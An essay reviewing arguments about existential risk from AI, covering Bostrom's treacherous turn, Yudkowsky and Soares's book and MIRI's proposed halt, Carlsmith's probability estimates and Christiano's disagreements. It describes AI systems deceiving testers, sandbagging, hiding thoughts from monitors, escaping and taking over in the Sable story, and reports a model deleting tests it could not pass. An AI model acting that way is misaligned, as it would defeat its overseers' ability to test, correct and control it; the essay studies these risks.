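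Bostrom then combines three claims: the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future alone, it could easily have a final goal that has nothing to do with people, and it would probably have reasons to gather resources and remove threats. Humans might be a threat. They also consist of useful atoms, and they depend on land, energy and other things that the machine could use. He concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He hedges, however, by phrasing the chapter's title as a question, "Is the default outcome doom?", and admitting that the reasoning has "some loose ends".

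### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that keeping an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well is not a reliable safeguard, because behaving well is itself a convergent means. An AI that shares its makers' goals will cooperate, but so will an AI with other goals if it understands that this is how to get released. The second AI will reveal its goals only when it is too strong to be stopped. Until then, it might deliberately fail hard tests to hide its abilities. It might also adjust its thinking if it suspects that its programmers are monitoring its mind.

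Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and describes how a reasonable society could let it happen. Driverless vehicles cause a few crashes and military drones kill some civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, from plenty of good data, that smarter AI is safer AI, and those who warned of disaster have been wrong for years. Then a laboratory tests a much more general system and finds that it too behaves better as it gets smarter. That conclusion holds for weak systems, but it fails for one smart enough to know what its testers want to see.

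A treacherous turn can also happen without the AI plotting anything. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it gives helpful answers and earns money, because that is the best way to please the sponsor. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that it could achieve its goal better by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

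This argument is awkward because good behaviour seems unable to count against it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that an aligned one would pass every test. If a misaligned AI would also pass every test, the probability of misalignment is still 50% after ten passes. But if a misaligned AI would have an independent 30% chance of failing each test, ten passes lower that probability to just under 3%.

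A lot depends on whether developers catch AI systems deceiving clumsily before the systems become good at it. They may get no chance to do so in a takeoff that lasts days, but they probably would in one that lasts years. They would then have to fix the cause of the deception, and not merely teach the AI to hide it better. Someone who expects gradual progress can therefore take the treacherous turn seriously and still be fairly hopeful about detecting it.

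### Goals fulfilled in ruinous ways

Choosing the AI's goal is hard because the AI may fulfil it in a way that violates its makers' intentions. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation". An AI whose goal is to make us smile could paralyse our faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI whose goal is to make us happy could copy our minds onto computers and replay a single minute of drugged bliss for ever. An AI whose goal is to avoid feeling guilty could delete the part of itself that produces guilt.

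Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might know we didn't mean this. But an AI whose only goal is our happiness has no reason to carry out what its programmers had in mind. Knowing what they meant would mainly help it pretend to follow their intentions until it no longer had to.

His most famous example is an AI that manages a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then a growing share of the observable universe, into paperclips. In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives two reasons why such an AI might eliminate people. They might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it could make more paperclips from the atoms in their bodies.

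Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't obviously help. If the goal is to make at least a million, the AI might be 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded after making them, but it can always raise that probability slightly by making more. Since it has no other goal, even a tiny increase justifies using any amount of steel. If the goal is exactly a million, Bostrom argues, the AI will stop making paperclips but may go on counting them, checking them for defects, and building computers to work out whether it has overlooked something. Accepting anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000 doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI still can't be completely certain that it hit the target.

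The paperclip example, which need not be read as a prediction, shows that a goal can be harmless in itself and still be disastrous when a very powerful agent pursues it without limit. It assumes that the agent cares about only one thing and gives no weight to side effects. Bostrom accepts that a different kind of motivation, or a penalty for having too large an impact on the world, might avoid the problem, but he claims that people can convince themselves they have found a solution much more easily than they can find one.

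### From possible goals to trained goals

The weakest point in the argument is the step from the goals an AI could have to the goals it will have. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom says that most of the final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. Perhaps they would, but nobody chooses an AI's goal at random from all the possible ones, so the fact that most possible goals are destructive would be only weak evidence about the goals AIs will have.

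The orthogonality thesis can't fill this gap. Bostrom explains in a footnote to the 2012 paper that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans, would be easy in practice. The thesis undermines one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence brings good values with it, but it doesn't give a reason to expect bad values.

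Bostrom tries to connect the two by arguing that simple goals are easier for people to code and for an AI to learn. It is easy to write a program that counts how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. A programmer who wants to get the AI working, and doesn't much care what exactly it will do, will therefore choose a simple goal.

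This argument was more persuasive when people imagined writing an AI's goals by hand. Companies now train language models to predict human text, then reward them for answers that people or other programs rate highly. Since the text is full of human values, a model can learn a great deal about kindness or fairness without anyone defining them in code.

But an AI can learn what people value without valuing it, as in Bostrom's reply about the AI that understands what we meant. Training rewards behaviour, and quite different goals can lead to the same behaviour while people are watching. An AI might give helpful answers because it wants to help, because it wants high ratings, or because it wants its makers to trust it until it can do something else. Which of these goals training tends to produce depends on how training works, and doesn't follow from either of Bostrom's theses. The near-certainty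 view requires a further argument that training will almost always produce the wrong goals, while the moderate-risk view requires only that this could easily happen.

### What Bostrom recommended

*Superintelligence* gives no overall probability of doom. Bostrom comes closest when commenting on a survey of AI experts. He says he has "a more polarized outlook" and thinks an extremely good or extremely bad outcome is somewhat more likely than something in between, but he doesn't say which extreme is more likely. He writes that superintelligence seems "somewhat likely" to arrive sometime this century, but doesn't claim that it is close. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones.

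Bostrom is clearer about why people might build something so dangerous. In a simple model of a race, several teams must divide their resources between speed and safety. If they are equally capable, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so every team ends up devoting nothing to safety. The danger falls if there are fewer teams, or if they benefit from each other's success. Telling the teams how well they are all doing increases the danger on average in this model, because close rivals then take more risks.

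Bostrom therefore favours collaboration, and a principle that superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity". One way to apply the principle is a windfall clause, in which a company promises to share with everyone any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. Making that promise today would cost a company almost nothing, since hardly any company expects to make that much.

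Bostrom did not call for a ban. In the interview, he describes the question of whether to stop building AI as "somewhat idle", since there was no prospect of people stopping. In the book, he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. The sensible thing would be to put it down and find an adult, but each child has a separate trigger, and there are no adults. He advises becoming as competent as possible before the bomb goes off, by working on what he calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence does, and on the strategic questions around it. He also advises building a community of researchers and donors who care about safety.

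Bostrom wants superintelligence to go well and expects great benefits if it does. He estimates that the reachable universe has room for at least 10^58 human lives, if they are lived as computer simulations of human brains. He hopes for a "compassionate and jubilant use" of the universe's resources. With so much at stake, even a small increase in safety is worth a long delay.

Bostrom also considers what would be best for people already alive, nearly all of whom will be dead within a century if nothing changes. A superintelligence that went well could almost certainly extend their lives indefinitely, but only if it arrived in time. He writes that faster progress therefore seems desirable for their sake, and that the chance of a much longer life probably outweighs some additional existential risk. This discussion takes up about a page of the 2014 book, and he still calls reducing existential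 risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. In 2026 he returned to the interests of people already alive.

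## Yudkowsky and Soares: extinction as the expected outcome

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a superintelligence could easily drive humanity extinct. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, think that it would. They mean the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose *Book Review* largely agrees with them, would only add "probably" before "dies". He specifies that the title refers to a superintelligence built under anything like present conditions with anything close to current techniques.

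In its position statement, *The Problem*, MIRI says its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Rob Bensinger wrote most of the statement, independently of the book, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it.

Yudkowsky began as an optimist. According to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), he founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence, and became worried soon afterwards. By 2022 he had almost no hope left. On 1 April that year he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the announcement's opening: "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

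In "AGI Ruin", another post from 2022, Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect alignment to fail. In a passage that Bensinger (2025) quotes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky said he would accept any method that gave good reason to believe a powerful AI "will not kill literally everyone". He wasn't asking for a mathematical proof of safety or an AI with exactly human values.

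The 2025 texts are just as pessimistic about alignment, but they put some hope in governments. *The Problem* makes five points:

1. AI progress won't stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can avert the catastrophe if they act aggressively enough.

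### No stop at the human level

MIRI's main example is the board game Go. Within about a year, AI programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. In three days, one program, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of Go to outplaying everyone, without training on any human games.

MIRI also points to physical limits on brains. A company can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, but a much larger human brain would need a wider birth canal. An intelligence explosion could then widen the gap between AI and human intelligence.

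MIRI exaggerates when it claims that AI vastly outperforms every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's statement objected that this was false for chess, mathematics, essays and computer code. A defender of the statement agreed that the wording was hyperbolic.

The claim that AI will surpass humans still stands after the correction, but the amount of warning we can expect changes. If AI systems stay close to human level for a few years, researchers can study them and use them to work on safety. One commenter thought three years near that level would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

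### Goals without desires

An AI can pursue a goal without wanting anything the way people do. MIRI illustrates this with Stockfish, the top chess program. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness, and if you block one of its plans, it switches to another. MIRI argues that any system needs the same persistence and skill at getting around obstacles to finish a long, complicated task in the real world. Companies want AI that can do such tasks, so they are trying to build AI that pursues goals.

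People can be obstacles too, including anyone who tries to switch the AI off. Here Yudkowsky and Soares apply Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence to systems that companies are already trying to build.

Stockfish is an awkward example, though, because it is relentless only on the chessboard and does nothing to stop you closing the program. An AI that runs a project for months would be different, since a good planner would foresee that someone might switch it off. But a system can be very persistent at a task and still stop when told to, as good employees do, so persistence alone doesn't show that it is dangerous.

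Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes a more basic objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer has since reposted the piece with some evidence against that objection. In an Anthropic experiment, AI models graded transcripts after learning that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished. About 74% of their grades were positive, compared with only 3% when a positive grade would bring the punishment. A preference for sparing someone punishment looks like a kind of want, though a fairly benign one.

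### Grown, not designed

The third point contributes most to the argument that catastrophe is expected rather than just possible. Developers build a modern AI by writing a learning algorithm, not by writing the system line by line like an ordinary program. The algorithm adjusts an enormous number of settings inside the system until its outputs score well. Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, compares this to designing the principle of evolution. People understand the procedure, but not the complicated networks it produces. There is no line of code where a developer could write down the AI's goal.

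MIRI separates the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue (outer alignment) from the problem of getting the AI to have that goal (inner alignment). Bostrom's AI that paralyses our faces into grins is a failure of outer alignment, because it faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. MIRI thinks developers are very far from being able to cause this kind of failure, because the AI would first have to adopt the goal they chose, and nobody knows how to make it do so.

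MIRI compares current AI training methods to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns which actions bring which results, but it doesn't come to care whether you live. MIRI expects training on human ratings to break down once people can no longer judge the answers. Inspecting the system's internals may not solve this problem. The abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous also make it useful, so there is no separate dangerous part to remove. Rejecting AIs that show dangerous thoughts during training may also favour AIs that hide them.

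MIRI also doubts that the companies are trying very hard. OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence in July 2023, saying that current techniques would not be enough, and disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations.

### Sugar, ice cream and evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about wrong goals with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors for a single result, passing on their genes. A taste for sugar and fat helped them do that because foods containing them were nourishing. People inherited the taste but not the aim of passing on their genes. Once they had the technology, they made ice cream, which they prefer frozen, and sweeteners such as sucralose, which provide almost no energy.

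Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could not have predicted all this. Similarly, an AI that companies train to be helpful may develop tastes that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. A superintelligence would have the technology to satisfy those tastes in ways that don't involve people.

The book illustrates this with stories about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) retells. In the simplest story, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unrealistic, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat with constant delight. In the next, it prefers artificial conversation partners, so it kills everyone and builds those instead. In another, strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation does, much as opioids affect the brain more strongly than ordinary pleasures.

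The philosopher William MacAskill objects that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would still maximise their offspring in a new environment, whereas AI developers are trying to build systems that keep their intended goals in new environments. He adds that developers can observe an AI in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also inspect its inner workings, at least partly, and train it not to seek power, which evolution rewarded. Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison. He expects that carefully breeding humans to be friendly and accept correction would probably work, though it might break down at abilities far beyond ours.

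Besides the evolution analogy, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some flaws in an AI's goals will be hard to notice and hard to fix, and that others will appear only after the AI has reflected on its goals or built new AIs. They write that if every flaw showed up early and had an easy solution, their warning would be "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore depends on how well developers can find and repair these flaws. Evolution offers no evidence about that, because no one was checking and correcting its results. The history of sugar and ice cream shows that training for one thing can produce a creature that wants another, which is good evidence that an AI's goals could easily come out wrong. It is much weaker evidence that they will come out wrong after years of people checking and correcting them, or that the AI will be indifferent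 to us, since evolution also produced people who love their children.

### The first critical try

MIRI's other reason for considering extinction expected rather than just possible is that developers must succeed on what it calls the first critical try. Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. But the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, and MIRI expects that many of the relevant problems won't appear in weaker systems.

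Progress might be gradual, which would allow more practice, but Bensinger argues that this doesn't remove the problem. If you tried to prevent a coup by giving your general only one new soldier a day, there would still be a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's loyalty before that day would be poor evidence of what the general would do afterward.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument with a dragon analogy in the comments on MIRI's statement. You may have years of experience with a baby dragon, but once it can burn down your city, the lessons from those years have to carry over on the first try. It doesn't help if the dragon takes a decade to grow up, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

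Yudkowsky imagines that 24 things change between the AIs that are too weak to kill us and the first one that can. Keen observers might notice 12 of the changes in weaker systems and foresee another 6, which leaves 6 surprises. Even without surprises, the odds can be bad if a single failure is fatal. If each of the 24 changes has a safeguard with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only 8%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 79%. The argument depends heavily on how reliable the safeguards are and on whether a single failure would be fatal.

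Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that a change in conditions always carries some risk but doesn't make failure probable, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agrees that the situation is frightening if the AI is planning a treacherous turn. But he argues that if developers have methods that stop weaker AIs from scheming, those methods won't necessarily fail at exactly the level of capability where a takeover becomes possible.

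Yudkowsky answered that methods are already failing. He said that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting software tests it couldn't pass, and that nobody had halted AI development until someone found a solution. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it changes the subject from whether gradual testing could work to whether anyone will do it carefully enough.

### Why the wrong goals would be lethal

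Like Bostrom, MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to want our resources and to see us as a threat. It adds that we could threaten the superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. We could also die as a side effect if the first one's rapidly multiplying factories gave off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

Some optimists hope a superintelligence would trade with us, because in economics even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

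To judge whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity, MIRI suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI admits that the scientists couldn't invent things ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. Similarly, a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times faster, because there is still traffic and the shopping itself takes time. But MIRI expects fast thinkers to plan more carefully and run fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do.

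Yudkowsky and Soares also describe one way extinction could happen. A company runs an AI named Sable on all of its chips at once to solve some hard mathematics problems. Sable uses the run to plan its escape and passes its intentions on to the weaker version that the company sells. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency and rent computers. They then release a virus that seems like a light cold but gives people cancer a month later. Humanity gives Sable huge amounts of computing power to search for cures, and Sable uses that power to become a superintelligence that no longer needs people.

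The step from takeover to extinction is weaker than the step from wrong goals to takeover. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone. An AI barely strong enough to take over might have to kill people to win, even if it preferred not to, while a far stronger one could let them live and still win. Permanent rule by an AI that spared people would still be an existential catastrophe, but the claim in the book's title that "everyone dies" would be false.

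### The proposed halt

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that someone can build it without destroying humanity. It thinks this could take several generations of researchers. The first step would be an "off switch", MIRI's term for the ability to shut down advanced AI projects quickly. Governments would track the chips needed for advanced AI, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who can order a shutdown.

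According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the book proposes that the leading countries sign a treaty to stop further progress in AI, and that anyone assembling a large number of AI chips accept inspections. Yudkowsky and Soares would require international monitoring for anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because such research would reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI.

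If a country refused to comply, the others would use the normal tools of arms control and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. They would strike even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt to last for decades, and tentatively suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment.

The demand for a worldwide halt follows from the claim about inner alignment. If nobody can give a superintelligence the goals they want, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) contrasts this view with the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over the others. The two camps largely agree about how quickly AI will develop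 and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it.

Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies would be impossible to implement and would "tank the global economy" if they were. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, asks in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) how they would do that. He points out that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the limit would not affect ordinary computer users. He adds that people could keep the chatbots they have, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow medical AI with proper oversight. Harms is right that giving up future growth is different from becoming poorer, though investors who have paid for new data centres would become poorer.

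The more serious difficulty is getting countries to agree. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has little doubt that the major powers could run an inspection system if they wanted one, but wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had said more about how to persuade them. They advise leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty, and everyone else to talk about the problem, protest and vote.

### Changes from Bostrom's argument

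Yudkowsky and Soares keep the outline of Bostrom's argument, including the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. They add an account of how training produces the wrong goals and drop most of Bostrom's hedging.

| | Bostrom (2014) | Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | the AI pursues a badly chosen goal too literally | the AI never acquires the goal its makers chose |
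| Source of the wrong goal | simple goals are easier to program | training instils unpredictable substitutes |
| Fast takeoff | more likely than a slow one, and central to the danger | fairly likely, but not necessary for the danger |
| Number of AIs | one may well dominate | one or many, with the same result |
| Probability of catastrophe | none given | over 90% without an aggressive policy response |
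| Policy | collaboration and safety research | a worldwide halt, enforced by strikes if necessary |

Bostrom also weighed the harm of delay to people who might die before a superintelligence could save them. That harm hardly matters to someone who is almost certain that the superintelligence would kill those people.

### Which premises the reviewers reject

Many of the book's critics are also worried about AI. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and recommends the book, but objects to how suddenly Sable, the AI in its story, becomes dangerous. Sable does so during a single run, using a "parallel scaling technique" that Yudkowsky and Soares invented for the story. People with more moderate views expect many competing AIs to improve over several years, with chances to catch them misbehaving along the way. Alexander thinks that if Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a jump, they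 should have defended it at greater length.

Collier thinks the whole argument needs a jump of this kind. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, we should get more than one chance to align it. Collier also doubts that much follows from developers growing AI systems, since Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write them by hand. And growing an AI from human text may make its motives more familiar. When Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage, it behaved more like a jealous ex-girlfriend than an alien. Developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

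Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms adds that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the Sable story so that the AI can't improve itself very much until humanity has lost control. Harms compares alignment to deflecting an asteroid, where everything we have learned from earlier spacecraft is relevant but we still get only one chance. So MIRI considers present research insufficient, and critics are wrong to think MIRI calls it useless.

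Collier replied in the comments on Harms' post that the case may be plausible without a sudden jump but isn't certain. That seems right. The asteroid comparison explains why there might be only one attempt, but people sometimes succeed at their first, especially after practising on something similar.

Shlegeris has some sympathy for the claim in the book's title if it comes with the condition "with techniques like those available today", but complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep dropping that condition. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, powerful AIs may have been around for years, and researchers may have seen many of them misbehave and learned from it. The conclusion that everyone will die anyway assumes that none of this will make enough difference. Shlegeris rejects that assumption and finds almost nothing in the book to support it.

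Bensinger tries to support this claim, partly by paraphrasing a colleague at MIRI. Researchers might hope that slightly superhuman AIs will solve alignment for them. The colleague expects such an AI to be stumped, unwilling to help, confidently wrong, or obviously unproductive. An AI too dim to notice that its goals conflict with ours probably can't solve alignment either. But the list omits an AI that helps a little, for example by running experiments or catching mistakes, and the critics' hopes rest largely on many small improvements of that kind.

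MacAskill wants to pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion, which he calls the "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He gives 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, and has put his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He worries that calls for a ban will make people give up. He once tried to persuade a donor who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. The donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it.

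In his reply to Bensinger, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the other work will be insufficient. Another commenter asks how anyone can be confident that it will be sufficient. MacAskill's question is the right one for someone who puts the risk above 90%, but a company that wants to go ahead should be asked the commenter's, because even a modest chance of killing everyone is a strong reason to stop.

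Some of MIRI's critics accept that much. Shlegeris would gladly endorse a book arguing that our survival is uncertain and that the public should demand that AI developers keep the risk of extinction extremely low. Bensinger told him that MIRI cares far more about agreement on slowing AI development and monitoring AI chips than about whether the risk is 20% to 50% or much higher.

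## Moderate estimates of the risk: Carlsmith, Christiano and others

Someone can accept most of Bostrom's argument and still estimate the risk at far below MIRI's 90%, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong and each of them might not. Carlsmith worked this out most explicitly in his 2021 report, where he split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

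### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith writes about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, since it could be mediocre at many other things.

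The premises all have a deadline of 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion in total (65%).
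5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to over 10%, though he did not change his figures for the separate premises.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the result most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an APS system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit both its abilities and those situations. Penalising every attempt to gain power that they notice in training might also help a lot. On premise 5, a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control. A disaster of that size could lead to recalls, new laws or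 an international ban.

The 5% accounts for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If somebody can, Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of about 8%. This figure is fairer to compare with the near-certainty view, which is also conditional.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries about the influence of the people he talks to most about AI, most of whom already fear it.

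### Soares's objection to multiplying

Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% was "much too low". In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave his own quick figures for the six premises. The last column below shows the result of being 95% confident of each one.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 95% |
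| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 95% |
| 4. Some do enormous damage | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| 5. They disempower humanity | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% | about 74% |

Even 95% confidence in every premise gives a total of only 74%. A total above 90% would require more than 98% confidence in each premise on average. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's totals comes from premises 3 and 5. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for those two and kept his own for the rest, his total would rise to 27%.

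Soares also objects to the method, which he thinks leads people into the "multi-stage fallacy". Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, so the answer depends largely on how many steps the writer chose. Soares thinks people also fail to raise the probabilities of later steps enough once they assume the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, we have learned that alignment is hard and that our institutions respond badly, which should make a total loss of control seem more likely.

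The same trick can make survival look unlikely. Soares imagines someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%), and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers aren't Soares's own estimates, but they seem as modestly uncertain as Carlsmith's.

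Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the argument about AI has at least three separate steps: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and we fail to solve it. His own three-step version also gives about 5%. He doubts that survival requires all three things on Soares's list, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. But he accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher figure for premise 5.

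The number of steps can't explain most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares estimates 77% with three steps and 69% with six, a difference of eight points, but he and Carlsmith are more than 60 points apart. Carlsmith says they differ because he takes hopeful possibilities more seriously on many separate questions, "and this adds up".

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to treating low estimates as the cautious ones. An estimate of about 5% means about 95% confidence that the catastrophe won't happen, and the commenter thought that careful study of a true claim shouldn't leave anyone so sure it is false. Low figures do need as much defence as high ones, but the commenter's standard is too strict, because events that good forecasters give a 5% chance still happen one time in twenty.

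Adjustments made after multiplying the premises' probabilities can affect an estimate more than the premises themselves. The 2026 post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes an initial estimate of about 37.5%, from combining 11 claims, that felt far too high to its author. Discounting it for possible biases reduced it to 3.38%. A year later, the estimate was five times higher.

### Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky

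Paul Christiano explains the moderate position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which is partly a reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". Christiano's essay opens with 19 points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. Once AI has a large impact, he expects it to make the world unrecognisable within years, or possibly months. He knows of no plan for alignment that is likely to work without a lot of revision. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to Covid made him less hopeful.

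A longer list of disagreements follows. Many of them concern how much practice people will get before an AI is strong enough to take over, and what they will do with that practice.

Yudkowsky often describes an AI that can easily build nanotechnology (molecule-sized machines) and overpower everyone. Christiano expects that before any AI can do that, less capable systems will have either transformed human research or killed us "in more boring ways". He thinks AI will improve itself by doing research much as people do, and will get better at it gradually. He also doubts that AI systems will hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to strike, because training selects for systems that do impressive things.

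Soares thinks ability can jump even when the underlying progress is smooth. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found that example fairly convincing, but pointed out that new technologies usually start poor. Aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet in 1903 and took time to reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic.

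Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right, but about different periods. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that AI might improve gradually until developers find a way to generate much better training data, and then jump to superintelligence. In that case, a lot depends on whether developers can stop at a system that does research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people.

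There may also be a delay between building a very capable AI and using it throughout the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* cites regulation as a very strong reason to expect a longer delay. But companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire IT departments, and an AGI could do that work itself.

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims about early failures. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments. For example, researchers can study how an AI learns to deceive its programmers long before any AI is strong enough to benefit much from deception. He worries that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He therefore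 thinks the lack of a second chance makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why early failures, or "warning shots", might not be enough. One, which Bostrom also gave, is that more capable systems may only get better at hiding their faults. Another is that people can understand a danger for a long time without stopping it. Climate change is an example, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

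Soares expects humanity to waste any warning it gets. He calls Covid a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith also found that example compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone can stop it, and thinks this could easily lead to worldwide research bans. Soares agreed that it might, but doesn't expect such a disaster, because few AI systems would be strong enough to kill 50 million people and too weak to kill everyone.

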